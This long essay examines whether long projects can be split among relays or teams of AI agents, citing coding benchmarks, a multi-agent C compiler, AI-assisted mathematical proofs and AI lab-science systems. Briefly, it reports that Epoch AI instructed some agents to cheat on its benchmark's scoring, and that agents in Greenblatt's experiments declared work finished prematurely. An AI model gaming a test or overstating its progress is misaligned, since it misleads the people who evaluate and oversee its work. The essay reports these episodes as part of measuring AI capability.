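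Agents in the relays sometimes replaced their predecessor's work. When they did, the final program satisfied both requests 26% of the time, compared with 55% otherwise. Showing agents the history of edits raised the share of hand-overs in which this happened from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request. But a record of earlier work helped in KC and Budathoki's experiment, where both agents had the same goal. The record may therefore need to explain what each change was for.

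A single agent can also get some of the benefits of a team by using written instructions for different kinds of work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this can nearly match a team's performance with far fewer tokens. The approach stops working well when the agent must choose among too many similar sets of instructions.

### How AI workers differ from people

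AI should need much less time to read than people do. With full logs, the opening prompts in KC and Budathoki's experiment had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take a person about an hour to read. An AI can read that much before its first action. If the reading time in the simple model falls from two hours to six minutes, a relay of eight-hour stints needs only 162 hours of labour for the 160-hour project.

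An AI can also pass on a much more complete record than a person can. An engineer who leaves a company can't give their replacement everything they saw and tried, but an AI agent can, as long as the record is short enough for the next agent to use. In Liu's games, passing on the full record eliminated the hand-over loss. Greenblatt therefore suggested that AI might soon become better than people at work split into short stints. If so, the performance of a relay of people would underestimate what AI could do.

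Agents can also write notes easily, but too many notes cause problems. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones, quoted in Willison (2025), compares a coding agent to a junior developer who has read every textbook but forgets everything except the last hour. Sticky notes on the developer's desk help at first, but a hundred of them are confusing, so somebody has to keep removing the old ones. Liu's results suggest also keeping the original record and writing each new summary from it.

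AI's main disadvantage is its weak long-term memory. A person who stays on a project learns to work on it much faster, while an agent that starts again from notes remains partly a newcomer. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* points out that in METR's test on its own code, AI performed about as well as its time horizon predicted only if the researchers used the contractors' completion times. Its horizon would have been much shorter if they had used the times of the maintainers, who already knew the code.

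Fast reading can make up for some of this loss. An agent that had never worked at Scalyr might still find a pattern in ten years of its fault reports, because the reports already exist. It would have more trouble with something an engineer had noticed but never written down, such as a part of the system that behaved oddly whenever somebody changed it.

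## Evidence from large software projects

An agent that rewrites an existing program doesn't need much of the unwritten knowledge that gets lost when one worker hands a project over to another. If it is unsure what the program should do in some situation, it can run the original to find out. Rewrites therefore show how far AI can get on a large project when every new worker can look up the whole specification.

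### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

*MirrorCode*, the source of the gotree example, consists of 25 such projects, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and cryptography. The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can run the original on any input, but it can't read the original's code or go online. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that an agent can't pass by storing the answers. The agent can run its own version against the visible tests any number of times.

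Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, so an agent can't submit code that calls that program. Epoch AI also told some agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

*MirrorCode* allows unusually large budgets. Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. On one of the biggest *MirrorCode* tasks, Epoch AI let a model work for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

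*MirrorCode*, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, reports that at least one run got a perfect score on 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best run on four others passed more than 99% of the tests. Gotree is in the second group, since its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt it in several programming languages for $100 to $400 each, so the 14-hour run was not a one-time success.

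The paper also counts pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, among Opus 4.7's successes. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any task in the largest size class. Both statements can be true if the pkl rewrite, like gotree's, narrowly missed a perfect score. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

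When Epoch AI published the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Failed runs usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs, such as a calendar. The benchmark's current leaderboard is harder, and its scores are not comparable with those from June. It leaves out the small programs and has models write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

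All the programs have public source code, so models may have seen it in training. Epoch AI screened for this by checking whether models could reproduce the code word for word. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did seem to have memorised, which suggests they weren't mainly copying from memory. But this check would miss vaguer memories, such as how programs of this kind are usually organised.

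### Why a similar benchmark gave a score of zero

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave models what looks like the same task in *ProgramBench*, but got nearly the opposite result. They asked nine models to rebuild 200 command-line programs, using the documentation and copies of the programs that the models could run but not read. No model fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best model, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs.

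Some of the programs are very large, such as the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite, but they can't explain a score of zero. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists 28 of the 200 programs as easy and only 29 as hard. Strict marking can't explain the score either, because *MirrorCode* also requires a program to pass every test.

The biggest difference is probably that agents in *ProgramBench* never see a test. When a *MirrorCode* agent fails 100 visible tests, the failures show that the program is unfinished and where to work next. A *ProgramBench* agent has to come up with inputs to try, compare the two programs itself and decide when to stop.

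Agents had up to 1,000 steps and six hours, but in 98.1% of runs they submitted their work before reaching either limit, so a bigger budget would not have helped in those runs. GPT-5.4 typically used only 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one go. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for the gotree rewrite.

The tests may also have been less fair. An agent with access to the source code wrote them, so they may cover behaviour that somebody with only the documentation would never think to try. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option. Critics disputed this, citing two commands of seqtk, a bioinformatics tool, that the tests cover but the documentation omits. The paper doesn't report how well people do on these tasks. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary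 of Epoch AI's early results, reports that people scored below 100% on *MirrorCode* when they had no tests to work from.

Within a week of the paper's date, one of its authors announced that GPT-5.5 had produced the first complete rebuild (Lieret 2026, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*). The model succeeded at two reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other.

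Agents had a reference program in both benchmarks, so having one is evidently not enough. They also need a list of where their version differs from it. In *ProgramGym*, a review session supplied one, and the model did much better with that workflow than without it. A cleaner comparison would run the same programs with and without visible tests, on equal budgets.

### A compiler built one failing test at a time

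*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes a much larger project, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked mainly from lists of failing tests. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The finished compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

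No agent managed the others. A typical session went like this:

1. A new agent starts with no memory of the project and reads the notes that earlier agents left about its current state.
2. It picks something that doesn't work yet, such as if-statements, and claims it by creating a file called "parse_if_statement.txt" in a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed that job, it picks a different one.
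3. It writes the missing code and runs the tests. To save time, it can run a random 1% or 10% of them.
4. It combines its code with the other agents' latest changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
5. The session ends, and a new agent starts from the first step.

On average, a session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the finished compiler. The average session lasted less than three hours, even if all 16 agents worked around the clock. No agent needed to understand the whole compiler, because the test suite had already divided the work into hundreds of small problems.

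Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added automatic tests for every change and stricter rules to keep agents from uploading changes that broke existing code. Without these checks, a relay can fix one test after another and make no overall progress.

The agents got stuck when they started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Together they achieved no more than one agent would have.

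Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. If one file among 1,000 was miscompiled, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten rounds. Agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

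The compiler had serious limits. It needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. It also produced slow programs, which were less efficient with all its optimisations turned on than GCC's were with all optimisations turned off.

Speed is easy to measure, and Carlini had put one agent in charge of it, so a missing check doesn't explain this failure. The speed of the compiled code may depend more on the design of the whole compiler than on hundreds of separate fixes. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

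Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights Lattner's point that design and long-term care of the code matter more as AI automates implementation. Lattner also expects AI to take on the work of rewriting and translating existing software. Building the compiler was similar work, since C has detailed specifications and GCC provides a reference for correct behaviour.

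People also did more for this project than the word "autonomous" suggests. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, and he, not the agents, found a way to split the kernel.

### Tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls projects like these ESNI tasks, meaning software tasks whose results an AI can check easily and cheaply and which require no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's suite. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

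Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours on METR's tasks. By these estimates, it would have a horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks, on ESNI tasks, but only three to five hours on the everyday work of an AI company. In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the actual 50% horizon on ESNI tasks was between a month and several years, if the AI could spend about as much as the human labour would cost. He thought the horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

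He attributes the gap mainly to repeated testing and fixing. An agent can build a test suite and then spend huge amounts of time using it to improve its program. A failing test will usually expose a bad decision, and the agent can try again, so mistakes rarely ruin the project (the section on errors gives the arithmetic). This works less well for software whose parts all affect each other, such as systems that run on many computers at once.

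Greenblatt tested this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and tools, then let a team of agents work almost entirely on their own. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but not in others. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative.

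If both estimates are right, the agents did between 1% and a third of each project. The code was low quality, though Greenblatt later developed methods he thought would have made most of it acceptable. The agents also tended to prioritize badly and to declare the work finished before attempting serious improvements. He had to remind them to keep going and to clean up their code. He expected 15 minutes of human advice a day to help a lot, because many of the mistakes would be obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

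These are one person's estimates, and he didn't name the projects, so nobody else can check them. He also tried much the same set-up on an AI research task that was easy to check but hard to improve on. It made far less progress there, equivalent to between a few days and just over a week of a strong professional's work. The agents could easily tell when an idea had failed, but they were bad at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue, so they mostly made small adjustments.

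### Beyond passing the tests

Most software projects have no finished original to compare with, and passing tests is only part of what their owners want. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades changes to existing projects by whether the projects' maintainers would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest of the models it compares, which means maintainers would turn down about half of that model's work.

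Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* separates working code from good design. Its 100 tasks include building features from realistic instructions and finding bugs that only show up when the program runs. A basic score counts solutions that work. A stricter, "tasteful" score also requires good design that fits the existing code. The first four rows below are from July 2026, as reported in Ehrenberg (2026), *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, and the last two are from Snorkel AI's later leaderboard. The last column divides the strict score by the basic one:

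| Model | Works | Works and is well designed | Well-designed share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than any other model in July, but less than a third of its solutions were well designed. Greenblatt thinks that models' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. The Opus results in the table fit this view, since the share of working solutions that were well designed hardly changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's share more than doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, so judgement of this kind can improve quickly.

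Bad design does little harm in a task that ends as soon as the tests pass, but it matters more when somebody has to build on the code later. In *ProgramBench*, even solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests were organised very differently from the originals. They typically had 3 files instead of 15, and far fewer but longer functions. That may be fine for a small tool, and some programmers prefer it, but it makes it harder for a newcomer to read only one part. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents that repeatedly extend their own code, and reports that quality problems accumulate.

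Two benchmarks from November 2026 measure how much this kind of dependence affects the final result. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. Each request would take several hours, and the model had to build on its own code from earlier requests. The best model solved 18.5% of the projects, and 38 were not solved by any model.

A model can succeed at most steps of a project and still get a score this low. If each project consisted of ten equally hard and independent steps, a model would need to succeed at only about 84% of the steps to complete 18.5% of the projects. But the steps are not independent, because early design decisions affect everything after them. Difficulty also varies a lot between projects, since there were many that all nine models failed.

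*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested agents on 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The agents received 241 feature requests, about 14 per product, and an automated user tested each product only when it was finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. With 32 test plans per product and a 98% pass rate, independent failures would leave about 52% of products fully working rather than 65%, so the failures were probably concentrated in a minority of the products.

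The feature requests in *ViBench 2.0* split the work in advance, as a customer would, but they don't identify what the agent has broken. Even so, over three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working products among those Replit has made public rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of building one fell by more than half. The low scores on chained tasks may therefore not last long.

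The results are weaker where the work isn't mainly programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Easy to split, easy to check or heavily trained on

The large successes have at least three possible explanations. If the projects succeeded because they split easily, AI should also do well on other work that splits, even if developers have never trained it on that work. If they succeeded because the results were easy to check, AI should do well wherever an agent can test its own results. If they succeeded because developers had trained AI on this kind of work, developers may have to repeat that training in every new field.

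The Linux kernel is the clearest evidence for splitting. The agents could check from the start whether the kernel compiled and ran, and their model and training stayed the same throughout. They made progress only when Carlini gave them a new test that let them work on different files. However, the test also gave better feedback, because it showed where the fault was. A check that locates errors also splits much of the task, so the first two explanations are hard to separate. The relay of people described in the previous section would benefit from such a check in the same way.

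*MirrorCode* and *ProgramBench* suggest that checks help agents apart from whether a task can be split up or is familiar. In both, an agent can add a program's commands and options one at a time, and all the programs are public code of a kind that models have seen in training. The agents with visible tests did much better, although differences in budget and fairness may explain some of the gap.

Greenblatt also thinks checking helps more while the agent is working than during training. In his view, models do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the developer can check during training, while the difference between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If the successes came mainly from training, the developer's ability to check should have mattered more. These comparisons are his impressions from using the models, not measurements.

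Training matters too. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The C language and its test suites were available to every model, so Opus 4.6 can't have succeeded only because the task had become easier to split or check. The rise from 3% to 53% on *ViBench 2.0* also came from better models, since the products stayed the same.

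It is less clear that models need training on the particular kind of program. Yang and colleagues had models write in a different language from the original program, which makes remembered code less useful. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models did slightly better. In *ProgramGym*, a small model gained less from training on similar projects than from the workflow with separate sessions. A general ability to read code, run tests and fix faults seems to carry over quite well to unfamiliar programs.

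For new software, somebody first has to define correct behavior, which agents in these projects could check by running GCC or the original programs. Agents can write their own tests, and Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write separate sets so that one bad test doesn't mislead the whole project. But these tests can only check for what the agents believe the program should do, so if they have misunderstood what the customer wants, they can pass every test and still build the wrong product.

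## Evidence from mathematics and the natural sciences

New proofs, unlike most new software, have an exact standard of correctness, so mathematics can show whether AI makes new discoveries when success is easy to recognise. Cotra's example of a task that can't be split was a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture. In 2026 AI settled many hard conjectures, and some accounts of how it did so are detailed enough to test whether such work can be split.

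### One attempt or many

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n on-off switches and a long list of conditions, each involving three of them, and the solver must find out whether some setting meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. On 16 October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that needs only

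2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works and the hypothesis is false.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens and had no human input. At the pace Cotra used, three tokens a second, reading that much text would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. It is also about 50 times as much text as GPT-5 could hold at once. Unless the newer model can hold far more, it must have worked in several sessions or discarded much of what it wrote. Neither would necessarily mean that it divided the problem into parts. The central idea was probably quite compact, since Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

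In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song divided the work with AI differently. They published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method without randomness took time proportional to n · α(n), where α(n) stays below five for any network that could exist. Theirs removes the α(n) factor, which researchers had been trying to do for decades. According to their account, quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its Ultra and Max effort settings, generated all the main ideas, and the three authors then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. This separates finding ideas from checking and explaining them, but there is no sign that anyone split up the search for the ideas.

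An earlier result looks even more like one undivided effort. Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose reasoning model, with no scaffold for searching through proof strategies, and the model disproved the conjecture. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, thinks people probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. In her view, the experts who later studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

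Other results came from many attempts. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function, a function closely connected to the prime numbers, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share proved to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude for a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed each other's work. The two sessions took 31 million output tokens, and Anthropic reports that Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

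A mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year also spends most of it on ideas that fail, and many people or agents can try different ideas at the same time. If each attempt has a chance q of success and the attempts are independent, N of them succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, then 650 attempts have a 48% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. So the search for an insight can be split even if the insight can't. But every attempt must be long enough to reach the insight. If the insight takes three months of continuous thought and each attempt lasts a day, q is zero and a million attempts won't help. Copies of one model may also keep producing the same ideas.

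OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was a much larger search. Its agents proved that a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI set a new model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. Navier–Stokes showed unexpected promise, so the company moved its computing power there. eNCA (2026) reports that 10,000 agents were exchanging messages by the final stage and that they reached a solution about 88 hours after the launch. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent running continuously. The effort cost OpenAI millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times as much as its earlier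 mathematical results.

The origin of the route is less certain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, although Scientific American notes that the two methods were similar. The route's origin affects what the result shows about splitting hard tasks, because knowing which route is promising can remove most of the search.

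Using more agents doesn't always mean dividing a problem into smaller parts. OpenAI prompted the model to delegate to as many as 64 agents when it worked on the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. Agents that check each other also produce fewer false proofs.

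### Dividing a proof into lemmas

Mathematicians split large proofs into lemmas, smaller theorems that they prove along the way. Suppose the goal is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Three lemmas are enough:

1. n³ − n is divisible by 2.
2. n³ − n is divisible by 3.
3. Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author can state the three lemmas first, with a placeholder for each proof. The checker confirms that the goal follows from them. Three workers can then prove one lemma each. The worker on the second lemma needs only its statement, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to read it. This almost removes two problems with splitting described earlier. Errors don't build up, because an accepted lemma stays proved whatever happens elsewhere, and newcomers can use a lemma without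 learning how it was proved.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked this way on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that they produced the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 theorems. The agents therefore used an average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem, including failed work, which is less text than even GPT-5 could hold at once.

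The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph of how theorem statements depend on each other. They used the graph to choose what to prove next. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it. As with the Linux kernel in Carlini's compiler project, the agents needed a better way to divide the work.

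The checker can't determine whether a statement without a proof is true. Someone planning the proof about n³ − n might ask for a lemma that it is divisible by 4, which no worker could prove, since n = 2 gives 6. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at judging difficulty. One expected a lemma to take days, until another noticed that its proof needed a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that was expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening.

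People wrote no mathematics for this project beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes told the agents what to prioritise. But the agents followed a route people had already found. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to close it. He was about to give up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work. This closely resembles Cotra's example, because a colleague who took over his notes would probably have left the discarded approach alone. The 11-day project shows that agents can split up the writing of an enormous proof, but they didn't have to find the idea that closed the gap.

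Proofs of this kind can be much cheaper. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The length of a finished proof appears to be a poor guide to how hard it was to write. *Clawristotle* describes a 10,445-line proof that took 10 days and cost about $6,300, and a 5,061-line proof that took 35 days and cost about $15,000.

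To prove something new, a mathematician must also find the right lemmas. In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard, who started the human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a 150-page proof with hundreds of steps, because models filled the gaps with plausible nonsense. Four months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. No single chain of reasoning could hold a proof that long, so people or AI must have split it, and there was no earlier proof to take the lemmas from. This is strong evidence that people and AI together can split even the hardest mathematics into smaller parts, but weaker evidence that AI can choose the approach without a mathematician. Anthropic also thinks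 that Lean helps Claude find new results, because Claude can use it to test a hypothesis on a partial proof before building on that hypothesis.

After the checker accepts a proof, someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof on 3-SAT gives a slightly slower running time than the paper does, although either running time refutes the hypothesis. This job is small because a statement is far shorter than its proof.

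Understanding the proof takes much longer. In October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) as saying that nobody could read the paper without AI help. The first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT paper was also unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Adapting a proof's method to a new problem requires this understanding, though an agent can cite the theorem without it.

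Another reason mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI is that its answers are clearly right or wrong, which suits reinforcement learning (The New York Times, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*). Developers can therefore train on it heavily, and agents can check their work as they go. Most experimental science offers neither advantage.

### The stages of a study

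Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an existing drug could reduce scarring of the liver. The researchers choose the question, propose a mechanism the drug might act on, design a test, run it on liver tissue, analyse the measurements and decide what they mean. The work has obvious joints, but some stages are much easier to hand to a separate worker than others:

| Stage | What a separate worker needs | When feedback comes |
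|---|---|---|
| Question | A good knowledge of the field | Often after years |
| Hypothesis | The question and the literature | After the experiment, though experts can give an opinion at once |
| Design | The hypothesis and what the laboratory can do | Partly at once, from simulations and sample-size calculations |
| Experiment | A full protocol, materials and practical skill | After hours to years |
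| Analysis | The data and how people collected them | Within minutes, though a bad method can run without an error message |
| Interpretation | The results and problems of every earlier stage | Often only after another study |

Data analysis is the easiest part of a research project to split off. A worker can take a data file and a question, write code and return an answer that somebody else can reproduce. Interpretation is harder to split off because the person doing it needs to know things that may not be in the data file, such as whether the treated tissue came from younger donors or the incubator failed one weekend.

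OpenAI (2026) lists research tasks that slow scientists down and that AI could help with, including reading the literature, turning ideas into mathematics and code, setting up simulations, checking calculations and deciding which experiments look most promising. A worker could do most of these with a short briefing and have somebody check the result within a day. Choosing experiments requires research judgement, and feedback on the choice can take as long as the experiments.

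### AI systems that share out the stages

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system that works mainly on hypotheses. A scientist writes down a research goal, and a supervisor agent assigns work to other agents, all based on the model Gemini 2.0. One proposes hypotheses from the literature, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs and adjusts their ratings, as in chess. Other agents combine or improve the leading hypotheses, group similar ones, and summarise recurring criticisms for the next round.

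The tournament provides quick feedback when experiments can't, but its points reflect a language model's ratings of how convincing the proposals are. Laboratory tests of a few proposals were encouraging. Specialists chose which of the system's suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia to test, and some slowed the growth of cancer cells. The system also suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs against some of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue. Neither test involved patients.

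In a third test, the co-scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found the answer after about a decade of work but had not yet published it. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. But an earlier paper by the team already contained part of the answer, and the team supplied a well-chosen question. The co-scientist replaced the step of forming the hypothesis, not the years of experiments that led to the question and confirmed the answer.

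Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, searches the literature, analyses data and interprets the results. A scientist gives it a goal and a data set, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, some agents analyse data while others search the literature. They record their findings in a shared "world model", a structured summary that the system uses to plan the next cycle. The world model serves roughly the same purpose as the Fermat agents' graph of statements, but no checker tests what goes into it. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run read about 1,500 papers and executed 42,000 lines of code.

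Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in a sample of its reports to be accurate. The rate varied a lot by stage:

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 57.9% |

If a conclusion relies on one statement of each kind and the errors are independent, all three statements will be right only 41% of the time. Interpretation was the weakest stage, as we would expect if it depends on all the others and gets the slowest feedback. These figures describe 2025 models. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the gap between stages may remain after error rates fall.

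Kosmos still produced useful work. Its reports described seven discoveries: three matched results it had not seen, and four were new. Scientists who worked with it estimated that a 20-cycle run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. That estimate covers work on existing data, so it excludes the time the experiments took.

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, included lab experiments in its research process. In 2025 Ghareeb and colleagues had it look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed helping cells in the retina to clear away debris. People tested the suggested drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed a second round, which led to ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. The agents chose the hypotheses and the next steps, but they relied on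 people for the lab work, and a result in cultured cells does not establish that a drug works in patients.

### Slow experiments and skills that nobody wrote down

Suppose each round of a project takes two weeks of thinking and ten weeks of experiments. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the project would go only 1.2 times as fast. If AI also chose experiments so well that the project needed half as many rounds, it would go 2.4 times as fast. Splitting the thinking into smaller tasks can't speed the project up much more unless the laboratory can also run more experiments at once or replace some of them with simulations.

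Later steps can be even slower. OpenAI acknowledges that turning the right idea into a product or treatment can take years. Governments are also trying to shorten the experimental part. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to connect supercomputers, experiments and manufacturing to speed up rounds of hypothesis and testing, according to a recap of an OpenAI event.

Laboratory skill can also be hard to pass on. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, some of whom couldn't say which details mattered. A protocol written by an AI would have the same gaps unless somebody had recorded the missing details. Automated laboratories could help, because a robot's instructions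 have to specify every movement, but such laboratories can do only some kinds of experiment.

Almost none of the results in this section required AI to find an important question. OpenAI took its problems from Erdős's collection and the list of Millennium Prize problems, and scientists gave the laboratory systems their goals. A conjecture's fame already reflects decades of judgement about what is worth proving. Agents could partly make up for poor judgement by trying more directions. For example, half of them could try to prove a conjecture while the other half try to disprove it, which would have helped with Erdős's unit distance problem. Trying more directions would help less in a laboratory, where each one may need months of experiments.

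### How far people have shared out discovery

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that does not naturally split into many sub-tasks. He invited anyone to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that resemble winning lines in many-dimensional noughts and crosses. He asked contributors to post small ideas as they had them instead of working alone. This became the first Polymath project. Michael Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) counts about 800 mathematical comments by 27 people in 37 days, after which Gowers announced that they had probably solved the problem.

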